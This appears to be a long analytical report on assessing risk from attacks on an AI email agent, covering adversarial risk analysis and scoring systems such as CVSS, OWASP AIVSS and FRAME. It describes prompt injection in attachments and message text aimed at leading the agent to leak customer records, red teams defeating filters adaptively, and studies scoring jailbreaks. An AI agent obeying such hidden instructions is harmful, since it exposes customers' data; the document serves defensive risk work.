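| Attackers | Successes, type A | Successes, type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
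| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B, but the defender concludes that type A is the greater weakness. Type B looks safe only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If the defender strengthens its protection against type A and attackers switch to type B, the success rate roughly doubles within each group. The elite success rate for type B comes from only 11 attacks, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value.

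The same could happen in the retailer's logs. Skilled attackers might hide instructions in attached documents while amateurs paste well-known phrases into the message. Attachments would then look dangerous in the logs and message text fairly safe, until the retailer blocks attachments and the skilled attackers start putting their instructions in the message text.

### Ratings that attackers can use

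Attackers who learn of a risk rating can make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem too unlikely to work. The attacker carries out the third instead, so the attacks ranked most likely now have no chance of happening.

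A different attacker, unsure what will work, might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would be just as accurate if the attacker trusted it. The experts could produce the same ranking for both attackers, but the true risk depends on how the attacker uses it.

The retailer can keep its ratings private, but some of the information behind them is public. Developers publish how often each type of attack succeeds against their models. An attacker can also infer the retailer's priorities from its defences. For example, if an agent refuses all attachments but follows every link, the attacker can tell that the retailer was worried about attachments rather than links.

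An attacker's patience affects the chance of success even if the attacker never sees a rating. Suppose that chance changes every day and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. An attacker who acts only when the chance is at least 50% waits about two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% takes about ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Both face the same system, with an average vulnerability of 50%. Brown and Cox therefore point out that "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" has no single value unless we specify how long the attacker will wait.

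An email agent changes less often than that, but a red team still measures V only for the version it tests. An attacker who checks each new release could wait for a vulnerable one.

### Two targets and an attacker who does research

Brown and Cox's main example shows that PRA can recommend the wrong defence even when the ratings stay secret and every probability in them is correct. An attacker who cares only about success has the resources for one of two attacks. Both sides know at the start that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, reducing the deaths at either to 200,000.

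On these figures, the attacker should choose B. A conventional analyst therefore sets the probability of attack B to 1 and recommends protecting B heavily. This recommendation is correct if the attacker learns nothing more before acting, because the expected deaths are 60% of 100,000, or 60,000, compared with 120,000 under light protection of both.

Now suppose the attacker can research B beforehand to learn whether it will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker carries out B and succeeds. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker falls back on A, which has a 30% chance of success. With no defence, the expected deaths are 600,000 from B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 from A.

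- **Protecting B heavily** saves 900,000 lives if the attacker uses B and none if the attacker uses A. The expected saving is 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- **Protecting both lightly** saves 800,000 lives wherever an attack succeeds. The expected saving is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence is now better by 36,000 lives. The only change is in the attacker's opportunity to learn; the budget, the losses and the defender's knowledge of each attack are the same as before.

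Research has no value to either side if its results can't change a decision. For example, if it could only move B's chance to 80% or 40%, and A's to 35% or 25%, the attacker would choose B whatever the results, and the defender should protect B heavily.

The defender may not know what the attacker can find out. Each possibility implies different attack probabilities.

| What the attacker can learn | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Chance of no attack |
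|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the attacker prefers A when both would work. A works 30% of the time, so the attacker uses it with probability 0.3. The attacker uses B only when A won't work and B will, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither would work and the attacker doesn't attack. Research on A alone, which Brown and Cox don't list, would give 0.3 and 0.7.

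Brown and Cox call such a collection an uncertainty set, meaning all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. (Their summary gives A's possible values as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the 1 should be 0 according to the pairs they list.) Even well-calibrated experts couldn't choose between the rows without knowing what research the attacker can do.

The example doesn't clearly support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks. They reason that this is the only case in which there may be no attack. But every attack that does happen in this case succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker learns nothing. The retailer can therefore suffer more harm even when fewer attacks are attempted.

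### The same choice for an email agent

The retailer faces a version of this problem in the following example, which uses invented figures. An attacker plans one campaign to steal customer records by hiding instructions in either an attached document or the message text. The attachment route has a 50% chance of success and the text route has a 20% chance. A theft that nobody notices costs the retailer $200,000. Its staff can watch one route closely and stop a theft there after $20,000 of damage, or watch both loosely and stop a theft on either after $40,000.

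The attacker may be able to practise on a private copy of the agent and learn whether a route will work. If both routes would work, the attacker uses message text because it takes less effort. The table gives the expected loss per campaign.

| What staff watch | Attacker can't practise | Practises on attachments | Practises on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments closely | $10,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 |
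| Message text closely | $100,000 | $102,000 | $84,000 |
| Both loosely | $20,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

Without practice, the attacker uses attachments and the retailer should watch them closely. With practice on attachments, the attacker uses them half the time and otherwise tries message text, which succeeds 20% of the time. Watching only attachments then costs 0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $30,000, while watching both costs 0.6 × $40,000 = $24,000. Watching both is now the better choice, so practice changes the decision, as it did with the two targets.

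How much an outsider can learn by practising is an open question. A private copy would lack the retailer's filter and instructions, so practising on one would be less conclusive than the research in Brown and Cox's example.

### What survives of the case for probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell and colleagues, who in 2010 had defended using PRA for terrorism. In the passages that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues argue that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, whether the analyst is judging an attack or a natural or engineered system. They regard expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

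Ezell also answered the criticism in a letter with a colleague, Collins. Brown and Cox (2011) quote and dispute its main points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell says that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. For example, an analyst who reasoned from the overall success rates in the table of elite and ordinary attackers would get the attackers' preference backwards.

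Ezell also complains that "toy examples" don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, and their examples do refute the claim that the formula is always a sound guide to spending. But the examples don't show how often the formula misleads in practice, or whether the alternatives would work at the scale of real problems.

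The two sides also disagree about forecasting. Ezell cites a US military project that aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that project, which found that simple models could come close to the target by predicting that the recent past would continue. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict. A similar model of attacks on email agents could score well in most months but miss each new method when it appears. But Brown and Cox go too far when they cite research on political forecasts to claim that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Experts' accuracy in predicting wars is weak evidence of how well they predict fraud against a retailer.

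Ezell is partly right, because a defender can treat the attacker's knowledge as one more uncertain quantity and put a probability on it. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a chance q that its attacker can practise on attachments, and that otherwise it can't practise at all. Watching attachments closely then has an expected loss of $10,000 + $20,000q, and watching both routes loosely has one of $20,000 + $4,000q. The two are equal when q = 62.5%, so the retailer only needs to judge whether practice is more or less likely than that. If the alternative is an attacker who can practise on both routes, the threshold drops to about 29%.

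Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker may learn, and say that doing so is important. Their examples rule out only an attack probability that the analyst fixes from the defender's own information and leaves unchanged when the defence changes. Many risk registers treat T this way.

### Letting the attack rate follow attractiveness

One remedy is to calculate T from the attacker's point of view. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, estimate how much an attacker expects to gain from each route:

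expected gain = P × G − (1 − P) × L − C

Here P is the chance of success, G the gain from success, L the loss from failure (such as arrest) and C the cost of the attack, all as the attacker perceives them. The assessor drops routes with no expected gain and reduces the expected gain of the others according to how likely the attacker is to know about them. Each route's share of the total is its attractiveness, and the model assumes that attackers choose routes in proportion to these shares. Multiplying each share by a baseline rate of attacks gives a yearly attack rate for that route.

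McGill and colleagues apply this to an invented chemical storage site. The baseline is one explosive attack every 25 years across a portfolio of sites. This site receives 1% of those attacks, 37% of the attacks on the site target one tank, and half of those come by vehicle through the main gate. At these rates, a vehicle attack on the tank through the main gate would occur about once in 13,000 years. Attacks on the tank by all routes give a combined risk of $18,899 a year, with each life valued at $6 million.

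They then test three controls. Better access control in one zone of the site raises the risk to $19,003 a year, and better detection in another raises it to $19,248. Both make it harder to carry explosives in on foot, so a larger share of attackers come by vehicle, and vehicle attacks are more likely to succeed and do more damage. Vehicle barriers cut the risk to $2,935 and cost $5,000 a year.

The arithmetic behind this result applies to any system, including an AI agent. If attackers choose routes in proportion to expected damage and their total number stays the same, closing a route raises the risk whenever that route's expected damage is below the average per attack. Suppose the retailer faces 20 campaigns a year. Each campaign does $2,000 of expected damage if it uses web pages the agent opens and $6,000 if it uses attachments. So attackers split into five campaigns using web pages and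 15 using attachments, for a total of $100,000. If the agent stops opening web pages and all 20 campaigns use attachments, the total rises to $120,000.

This depends on how many attackers give up. If four of the five displaced attackers give up, the total falls to $96,000. McGill and colleagues acknowledge that their constant baseline is a simplification, because attackers may also switch to a different type of attack. They offer a version without a baseline, which gives each threat's share of the risk but no yearly figure.

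The proportional rule is another assumption. If attackers at the chemical site always chose the most damaging route, they would all come by vehicle, and the risk would be about $30,000 a year instead of $18,899. For the email agent, the retailer would have to estimate P, G, L and C for people it has never met. It could easily find out the cost of sending an email, but would struggle to find out the price of stolen records or how much attackers fear arrest.

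### Finding the attacker's best response

Instead of the formula, Cox prefers a two-level optimisation, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. Brown, Carlyle and Wood (2008), in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, apply this approach to bioterrorism. The main inputs are a table of the expected damage for every combination of defence and attack, and the cost of each defence. Part of their small numerical example looks like this.

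| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Costs 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Costs 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Costs 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

An analyst who gave each attack a one-third chance would find that the defence costing 2 reduces average damage from 10 to 7.3. But an attacker who can see the defence would choose attack 1, which still does 10 units of damage, so the defence would not reduce the damage.

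Brown and colleagues add a third stage, in which the defender uses whatever resources it bought beforehand to limit the damage after an attack. For the defence costing 3, this reduces the worst case from 8 to 6.5, because the defender can divide its response between the two most damaging attacks. The output is a choice of defence for each budget and the attacks that defence would provoke. The calculation produces the attack probabilities, as the National Academies committee wanted.

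The defender doesn't need to estimate the attacker's motives, but has to assume that the attacker sees the defence and wants to do as much damage as possible. The committee notes that if the attacker wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. A thief who wants saleable records, for example, has no interest in maximising the retailer's legal costs, so the worst case is an upper limit on the retailer's expected loss. This holds only if the table includes every route, and someone still has to estimate the damage in each cell.

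Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) replaces the assumption of a worst-case attacker with a range of possible attackers. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a response to conventional risk analysis, which can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and to game theory, which usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. ARA models the problem from the defender's side and treats what the defender doesn't know about the attacker as uncertainty.

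*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) uses ARA for the case where the attacker sees the controls before deciding. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) solves the same kind of problem backwards, starting with the attacker's decision:

1. For each possible defence, describe the attacker's options, with probability distributions for what the attacker wants and believes.
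2. Draw one set of values from those distributions and find the attack that is best for that attacker. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability under that defence.
3. Choose the defence with the best expected result for the defender, given those probabilities.

The following example applies the method to the email agent, using invented numbers. An attack through an attachment costs the attacker $1,000 to prepare and succeeds 30% of the time. An attack through message text costs $200 and succeeds 10% of the time. The retailer doesn't know what the records are worth to the attacker, and considers every value from $0 to $10,000 equally likely. If the records are worth less than $2,000, neither attack is profitable. Between $2,000 and $4,000, message text is the better choice, and above $4,000, attachments are. So 20% of potential attackers do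 nothing, 20% use message text and 60% use attachments. The chance that a potential attacker steals a record is 0.2 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

Now the retailer stops the agent from opening attachments. Every attacker who preferred attachments values the records at more than $4,000, so message text is still profitable for all of them and they switch to it. As a result, 80% of potential attackers use message text, and the chance of theft is 8%. The control is worth having, but the remaining risk is four times the 2% that an assessor would estimate by simply deleting the attachment route.

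The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of the records. If they are worth at most $3,000 to anyone, nobody was using attachments before the control was added, so it has no effect. ARA makes such assumptions explicit but can't provide evidence for them.

ARA also becomes difficult in larger problems. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains that when neither side sees the other's choice, the defender has to model how the attacker models the defender, and the reasoning can continue through further levels. The retailer can probably avoid this, since an attacker can probe the agent before committing to a method. The size of the models is harder to avoid. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that models with many decisions and detailed outcomes grow exponentially, and that the defender must also model an attacker's decision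 process that is typically just as large. The paper reports no known general-purpose algorithm for such models.

### Minimising the worst expected loss

If the retailer can't justify any distribution for what the attacker knows, it can use the uncertainty set directly. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the retailer calculates the expected loss of each defence under every set of probabilities in the uncertainty set, then chooses the defence with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

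In the retailer's table of practising attackers, the worst expected loss is $48,000 for watching attachments closely, $102,000 for watching message text closely and $24,000 for watching both loosely. Watching both loosely is therefore the robust choice. If the attacker turns out to be unable to practise, however, the retailer's expected loss with this choice is $20,000 instead of $10,000.

To use this method, the retailer has to list what attackers might be able to learn, but it doesn't have to judge which is most likely. The result depends heavily on that list. If the retailer leaves out practice, it will watch only attachments. If it adds an attacker who can evade the staff on any route, every option has the same worst case of $200,000 multiplied by that attacker's chance of success, and the method can't distinguish between the options. A sensible list contains attackers for whom the retailer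 can describe a plausible way of getting the information.

### Re-rating every route after a control

The retailer can apply the main lesson of this research without a formal model, by giving the attacker another move whenever it considers a control:

1. **Rate every route as it is now.** Include routes to the same asset that don't involve the agent, such as the telephone line where staff look up customer records.
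2. **Add the control.** Change V or C for the routes it affects, and note what an attacker could find out about it by probing.
3. **Let the attacker choose again.** Reassign the campaigns from the affected routes under at least two assumptions, for example that those attackers all give up, and that they all move to the best remaining route.
4. **Re-rate all the routes.** Compare the totals before and after, and look for routes whose rating has risen.

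Suppose the retailer expects 20 campaigns a year and would lose $20,000 to each one that succeeds. Twelve use attachments and have a 30% chance of success each, six use message text and have a 10% chance, and two use the telephone and have a 15% chance. The retailer is considering blocking attachments.

| Route | Before | After, if blocked attackers give up | After, if they all use the telephone |
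|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments | $72,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Message text | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Telephone | $6,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $18,000 | $54,000 |

On these assumptions, the control saves between $36,000 and $72,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $36,000. The telephone line's risk may rise sevenfold even though nobody has changed the line, so an assessor who re-rated only the email agent would miss the increase.

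The 15% chance of success by telephone is based on the few attackers who already used it, and those who switch to it may be more skilled. If they succeed 30% of the time, as they did with attachments, the total returns to $90,000 and the control saves nothing. The retailer should have the red team members who were best at attacking through attachments try the telephone line before it relies on the lower figure.

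## Scoring formulas for AI vulnerabilities

Re-rating every route by hand takes a lot of judgement, so a second assessor could easily reach different totals. A scoring formula is meant to reduce that disagreement. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a published calculation turns the answers into a number, so the retailer can compare a weakness in its email agent with one in its payment page. In most of these formulas, however, far more of the questions are about how bad an attack would be than how often it will happen.

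### What CVSS measures

Security teams already rank software flaws with CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 score. In version 4.0, the base score depends on the answers to eleven questions about the flaw. Five answers describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what access rights it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system, and three describe the same kinds of damage to systems connected to it. NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator* calculates the score from these answers and lets users refine it with further details.

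In a prompt injection against the retailer's agent, the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, needs no account and doesn't have to wait for an employee to act. Each of these conditions raises the score. The theft of customer records raises it further because it damages confidentiality.

None of the eleven questions is about how many people will attack. A flaw that is easy to exploit probably attracts more attackers, but it has the same base score in a jeweller's system that criminals probe every day as in a village library's system that nobody has tried to attack. In the formula R = T × V × C, CVSS covers C and part of V but leaves out T, so it measures severity. An assessor who uses the score as a likelihood is assuming that attackers mostly use the most severe flaws.

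CVSS also works best when a flaw does about the same damage wherever the software runs, but the damage from a prompt injection depends on the deployment, mainly on which records and tools the agent can access.

### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests how well existing scores distinguish between attacks on language models. It uses seven types of attack, with eight examples of each. Two types are jailbreaks, one with access to the model's internals and one without, and a third is prompt injection. The other four mislead a model into a wrong answer, reveal whose data it was trained on, copy the model, or plant hidden behaviour in it during training.

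The researchers scored all 56 attacks with CVSS, OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology, DREAD (which averages five scores from 0 to 10) and SSVC (which uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score). Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, rated each factor. The researchers then averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

For the numerical systems, they calculated each factor's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For CVSS and SSVC, whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same answer and rises as the answers become more evenly spread. They concluded that scores varied little between attacks, and that factors with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS, were especially poor for distinguishing attacks.

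All 24 jailbreaks and prompt injections have the same CVSS answers for the attacker's location (anywhere on the network) and for damage to availability (none), and 23 have a low impact on confidentiality. These three answers barely help to rank the attacks. The total scores vary more, from 5.4 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical) with CVSS and from 5.8 to 8.0 with DREAD.

A factor whose scores vary little doesn't help to rank these particular attacks, but it may still be accurate, because the attacks may really be similar in that respect. For example, anyone can send a prompt injection over the internet, so a scale that gave injections different scores for the attacker's location would be less accurate. High variation wouldn't prove that a score is valid, since random numbers also vary. To test validity, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of how much harm each attack does, and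 no such measure exists for most of these attacks.

The rating method probably also affected how much the scores varied. Averaging three ratings reduces variation by pulling extreme values towards the middle. The researchers may have increased it by asking GPT-4o for distinct evaluations after it gave two jailbreaks identical scores under OWASP's methodology. GPT-4o then changed some of those scores, so some of the remaining differences may reflect the request more than the attacks.

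Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their raters on nine known software flaws that already had official assessments. The CVSS answers matched exactly for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers matched for only one. They attribute the differences mainly to changes since the first assessments. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official CVSS scores in training, which would make the seven matches less impressive. The ratings also contain at least one error. Four jailbreaks have identical CVSS answers, but three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1. Identical answers should always give the same score.

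The study is good evidence that general-purpose scores are a poor way to rank attacks in the abstract. It provides much less evidence about how well they rate a single deployment, where the assessor knows what the agent can access.

### How AIVSS adds the agent's capabilities

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for how a system is deployed. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP's example is a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor on its own.

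The latest version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 1.0 was due in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025).

The assessor scores each of ten capabilities at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column of the table gives plausible scores for the retailer's agent, assuming that it remembers earlier correspondence and that its logs don't record why it took an action.

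| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | acts alone only where little is at stake | acts alone in live systems | 1 |
| Tools | none, or read-only | reads and writes within tight limits | broad, powerful access | 1 |
| Language | takes structured input only | uses language to answer, not to act | language directly drives actions | 1 |
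| Context | ignores its surroundings | uses narrow signals | broad signals drive decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | same input, same result | varies within strict limits | varies widely | 1 |
| Opacity | every decision is traceable | partial logs | nobody can tell why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | no memory | remembers within a session | remembers across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | one fixed account | limited switching | takes on other roles freely | 0 |
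| Multi-agent | works alone | works with one or two known agents | part of a complex network | 0 |
| Self-modification | fixed | can change its own settings | can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The factors add up to 7. The assessor then calculates the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

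AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place. A score of 9.0 or above is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

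Suppose the flaw in the retailer's agent has a CVSS score of 6.0, which is 4.0 below the maximum of 10. With a public exploit, the uplift is 4.0 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.7, so the score is 8.7 before any mitigation.

| Exploit | Mitigation | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None or weak | 8.7 | High |
| Public | Partial | 7.2 | High |
| Public | Strong | 5.8 | Medium |
| None known | None or weak | 7.4 | High |
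| None known | Strong | 5.0 | Medium |

The retailer may find it hard to choose a threat multiplier. Prompt injection techniques are public, but nobody has published an exploit for this retailer's combination of model, instructions and database. The choice between 0.97 and 0.50 changes the score by 1.3 points. The public techniques are probably the better guide, because an attacker only has to adapt their wording.

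### Why the defaults are high

An assessor who has no better information uses 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor, which together give a score close to the maximum for that flaw and agent. OWASP gives two reasons for treating a published exploit almost like an attack in progress. Many exploits against agents are ordinary sentences, so an attacker doesn't have to adapt any code to the target. Attackers also increasingly use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack, which shortens the time between publication and use.

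OWASP argues that defences for AI agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested, so the assessor has to show that a mitigation works before lowering the score. This is the right requirement, because adaptive attackers have often defeated defences that did well in static tests.

The numerical values have less support. OWASP says that its designers chose the 0.67 by consensus and that it is provisional. It plans to adjust the number once organisations report how well their mitigations work. OWASP justifies a lower limit by arguing that no mitigation can fully anticipate how agents behave. This supports a limit above zero, but it would support 0.3 or 0.9 equally well. Similarly, the arguments for the threat multiplier support a number close to 1 for published exploits, but they give no reason why an unknown exploit should halve the uplift.

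### When a strong mitigation fails

Suppose the retailer installs a filter and tests it with 400 stored attack emails, all of which fail. The assessor records a strong mitigation, the score drops from 8.7 to 5.8, and the retailer postpones further work because the flaw is now rated only Medium. A red team then attacks the agent again, rewriting each email after seeing the reply, and steals a record in most of its campaigns. The filter no longer counts as effective, so the factor returns to 1.00 and the score to 8.7, even though only the evidence about the filter has changed.

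The assessor could have avoided this by following OWASP's definitions closely. They require a strong mitigation to be validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. A mitigation that nobody has tested against realistic adversaries is at best partial, and rating it that way would have given a score of 7.2 and kept the flaw at High. The retailer should reserve the strong rating (0.67) for controls that have held up in an adaptive test, or that work regardless of what the attacker writes, such as a database account limited to one verified customer's records.

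This judgement about the mitigation limits the flaw's final score. The score before mitigation can't exceed 10, so a flaw with a strong mitigation can score at most 6.7. It can't be rated High or Critical, however much damage it would do if the mitigation failed. A flaw with a partial mitigation can score at most 8.3, so it can't be rated Critical. A manager who needs approval to release anything rated High therefore has an incentive to describe the mitigation as strong.

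The three levels also hide large differences between controls. If one control cuts the success rate of campaigns from 60% to 6% and another cuts it to 0.06%, the expected loss falls by 90% and 99.9% respectively, but AIVSS may lower the score by the same 33% for both. To show how much the rating relies on the filter, the retailer could report both scores, 5.8 with the filter and 8.7 without it, and name the test that justifies the difference.

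### Testing the AIVSS formula

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the distances between them have no fixed meaning. It tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But the same problem affects the formula itself, which adds ten ordinal factors, subtracts an ordinal CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the results. Adding the factors assumes, for example, that an agent's danger increases by the same amount whether it gains long-term memory or the ability to rewrite its own tools.

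As in OWASP's older methodology, all factors have equal weight, so the one that decides whether an attack is possible may barely change the score. For example, if the retailer limits the agent's database account to the verified customer's own records, the tools factor drops only from 1 to 0.5 and the score from 8.7 to 8.5. The score falls to 5.7 if the assessor also counts the limit as a strong mitigation, and further if they also lower the CVSS score because less data is exposed. Two careful assessors could record the same control in different places and end up a whole level apart. OWASP lists the most important factors for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't give them extra weight.

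The CVSS score, which OWASP calls a floor to which the agent's capabilities add, is a floor only when there is no mitigation. In the retailer's agent, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 and a public exploit scores 9.7 without mitigation and 6.5 with a strong mitigation. It is reasonable for the score to fall when a defence works, but a reader who treats the CVSS score as a minimum would wrongly conclude that this flaw's CVSS score was 6.5 or lower.

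The formula can also rate a harmless flaw as Medium. A flaw that does no damage has a CVSS score of 0, but the uplift for the retailer's agent is then 10 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 6.8. OWASP describes the capabilities as force multipliers, but the formula adds their effect to the CVSS score. If it multiplied the score instead, a harmless flaw would still score 0.

The formula is easier to understand in a different form. Without mitigation, it moves the CVSS score a fixed share of the way towards 10, and for the retailer's agent with a public exploit that share is 68%. If the factors are the same for every flaw in this agent, two consequences follow:

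- The flaws stay in the same order as their CVSS scores, but the distances between them shrink by about two thirds.
- Every flaw with a CVSS score from 0.5 to 6.7 is High, and every flaw from 6.8 upwards is Critical.

Nearly everything on the retailer's list would then be High or Critical, and the retailer would be instructed not to rank by decimals within a level. OWASP asks assessors to score the factors separately for each flaw, which can change the order, though it doesn't change much in OWASP's own ten examples.

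| OWASP's example | CVSS | Sum of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Compromised software library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Interference with a water supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
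| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Missing logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS spreads these examples over all four levels, from Low to Critical, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. Only impersonation and cascading failures change places, and OWASP tells assessors to treat their new scores, 9.3 and 9.4, as equivalent. OWASP says amplification can significantly change the order of findings, which the formula allows but these examples don't demonstrate.

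The example with the lowest base score also depends on a doubtful CVSS answer. In it, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP records that the attack needs user interaction because the attacker has to take part in a dialogue, but in CVSS, user interaction means action by someone other than the attacker. Llama 3.2 made the same mistake with jailbreaks in the study of 56 attacks, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan had to correct it. Without the mistake, the base score would be higher than 2.1, and OWASP's main example of a minor flaw made serious by its surroundings would be less striking.

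AIVSS, like MATRA, has no input for the number of attempts. Its threat multiplier records only whether an exploit exists. AIVSS is most useful as a structured list of capabilities. If the retailer sees that persistence raises the score, and the agent doesn't need to remember old correspondence, the retailer can remove the memory regardless of exactly how much it adds. The formula adds little to what CVSS already offers for ranking flaws within one agent.

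### FRAME: using published success rates

AIVSS leaves it to the assessor to judge how well an attack works. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, take that information from published research instead. Their method covers machine-learning systems of many kinds and works through a list of possible attacks in five steps:

1. **Feasibility.** The system's owner chooses one type of attacker and answers questions about what that attacker can do, such as send inputs or alter the training data. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies the numbers relevant to an attack, takes the logarithm and rescales the results from 0 to 1.
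2. **Success rate.** FRAME searches a database of published experiments for similar attacks on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it averages looser matches and gives the closer ones more weight.
3. **Likelihood.** It multiplies feasibility by the success rate. It does this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as stickers on a road sign, and then combines the two.
4. **Impact.** The owner rates from 0 to 1 how serious each kind of damage would be, and FRAME combines the ratings for the damage that the attack can do.
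5. **Score.** The risk score is 10 × likelihood × impact.

For example, a digital attack with a feasibility of 0.8 and a published success rate of 50% has a likelihood of 0.4. If it causes two kinds of damage, rated 0.9 and 0.5, the impact is 1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, and the score is 3.8. The equation in the paper omits the "1 −", which would give an impact of 0.05 and make the score fall as damage became more serious. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper describes impact as rising with severity.

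Multiplying avoids the problem with the averages in OWASP's older methodology, because one unmet condition makes the feasibility zero. The rescaling loses some of this advantage. Suppose three attacks have raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so FRAME first adds a tiny number, such as one millionth, to each. The rescaled values are then 1, 0.70 and 0. The second attack was 50 times less feasible than the first, but now looks only 30% less feasible. The easiest attack on the list also always gets 1, even in a system where every attack is difficult, so the retailer can't use FRAME to compare two systems.

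Success rates from experiments are better evidence than an assessor's impression, but only if the experiments resemble the system being rated. More than half of the publications in the database (56%) are about computer vision and relatively few are about language, so an assessor of an email agent would often have to rely on experiments that only loosely match it. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which raises the average success rate. GPT-4o extracted the records from the papers, and a manual check of 50 of them gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

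The papers also define success and count attempts differently, so FRAME can average an attack success rate (ASR) for a single attempt with an ASR over many attempts.

### How far experts' agreement validates FRAME

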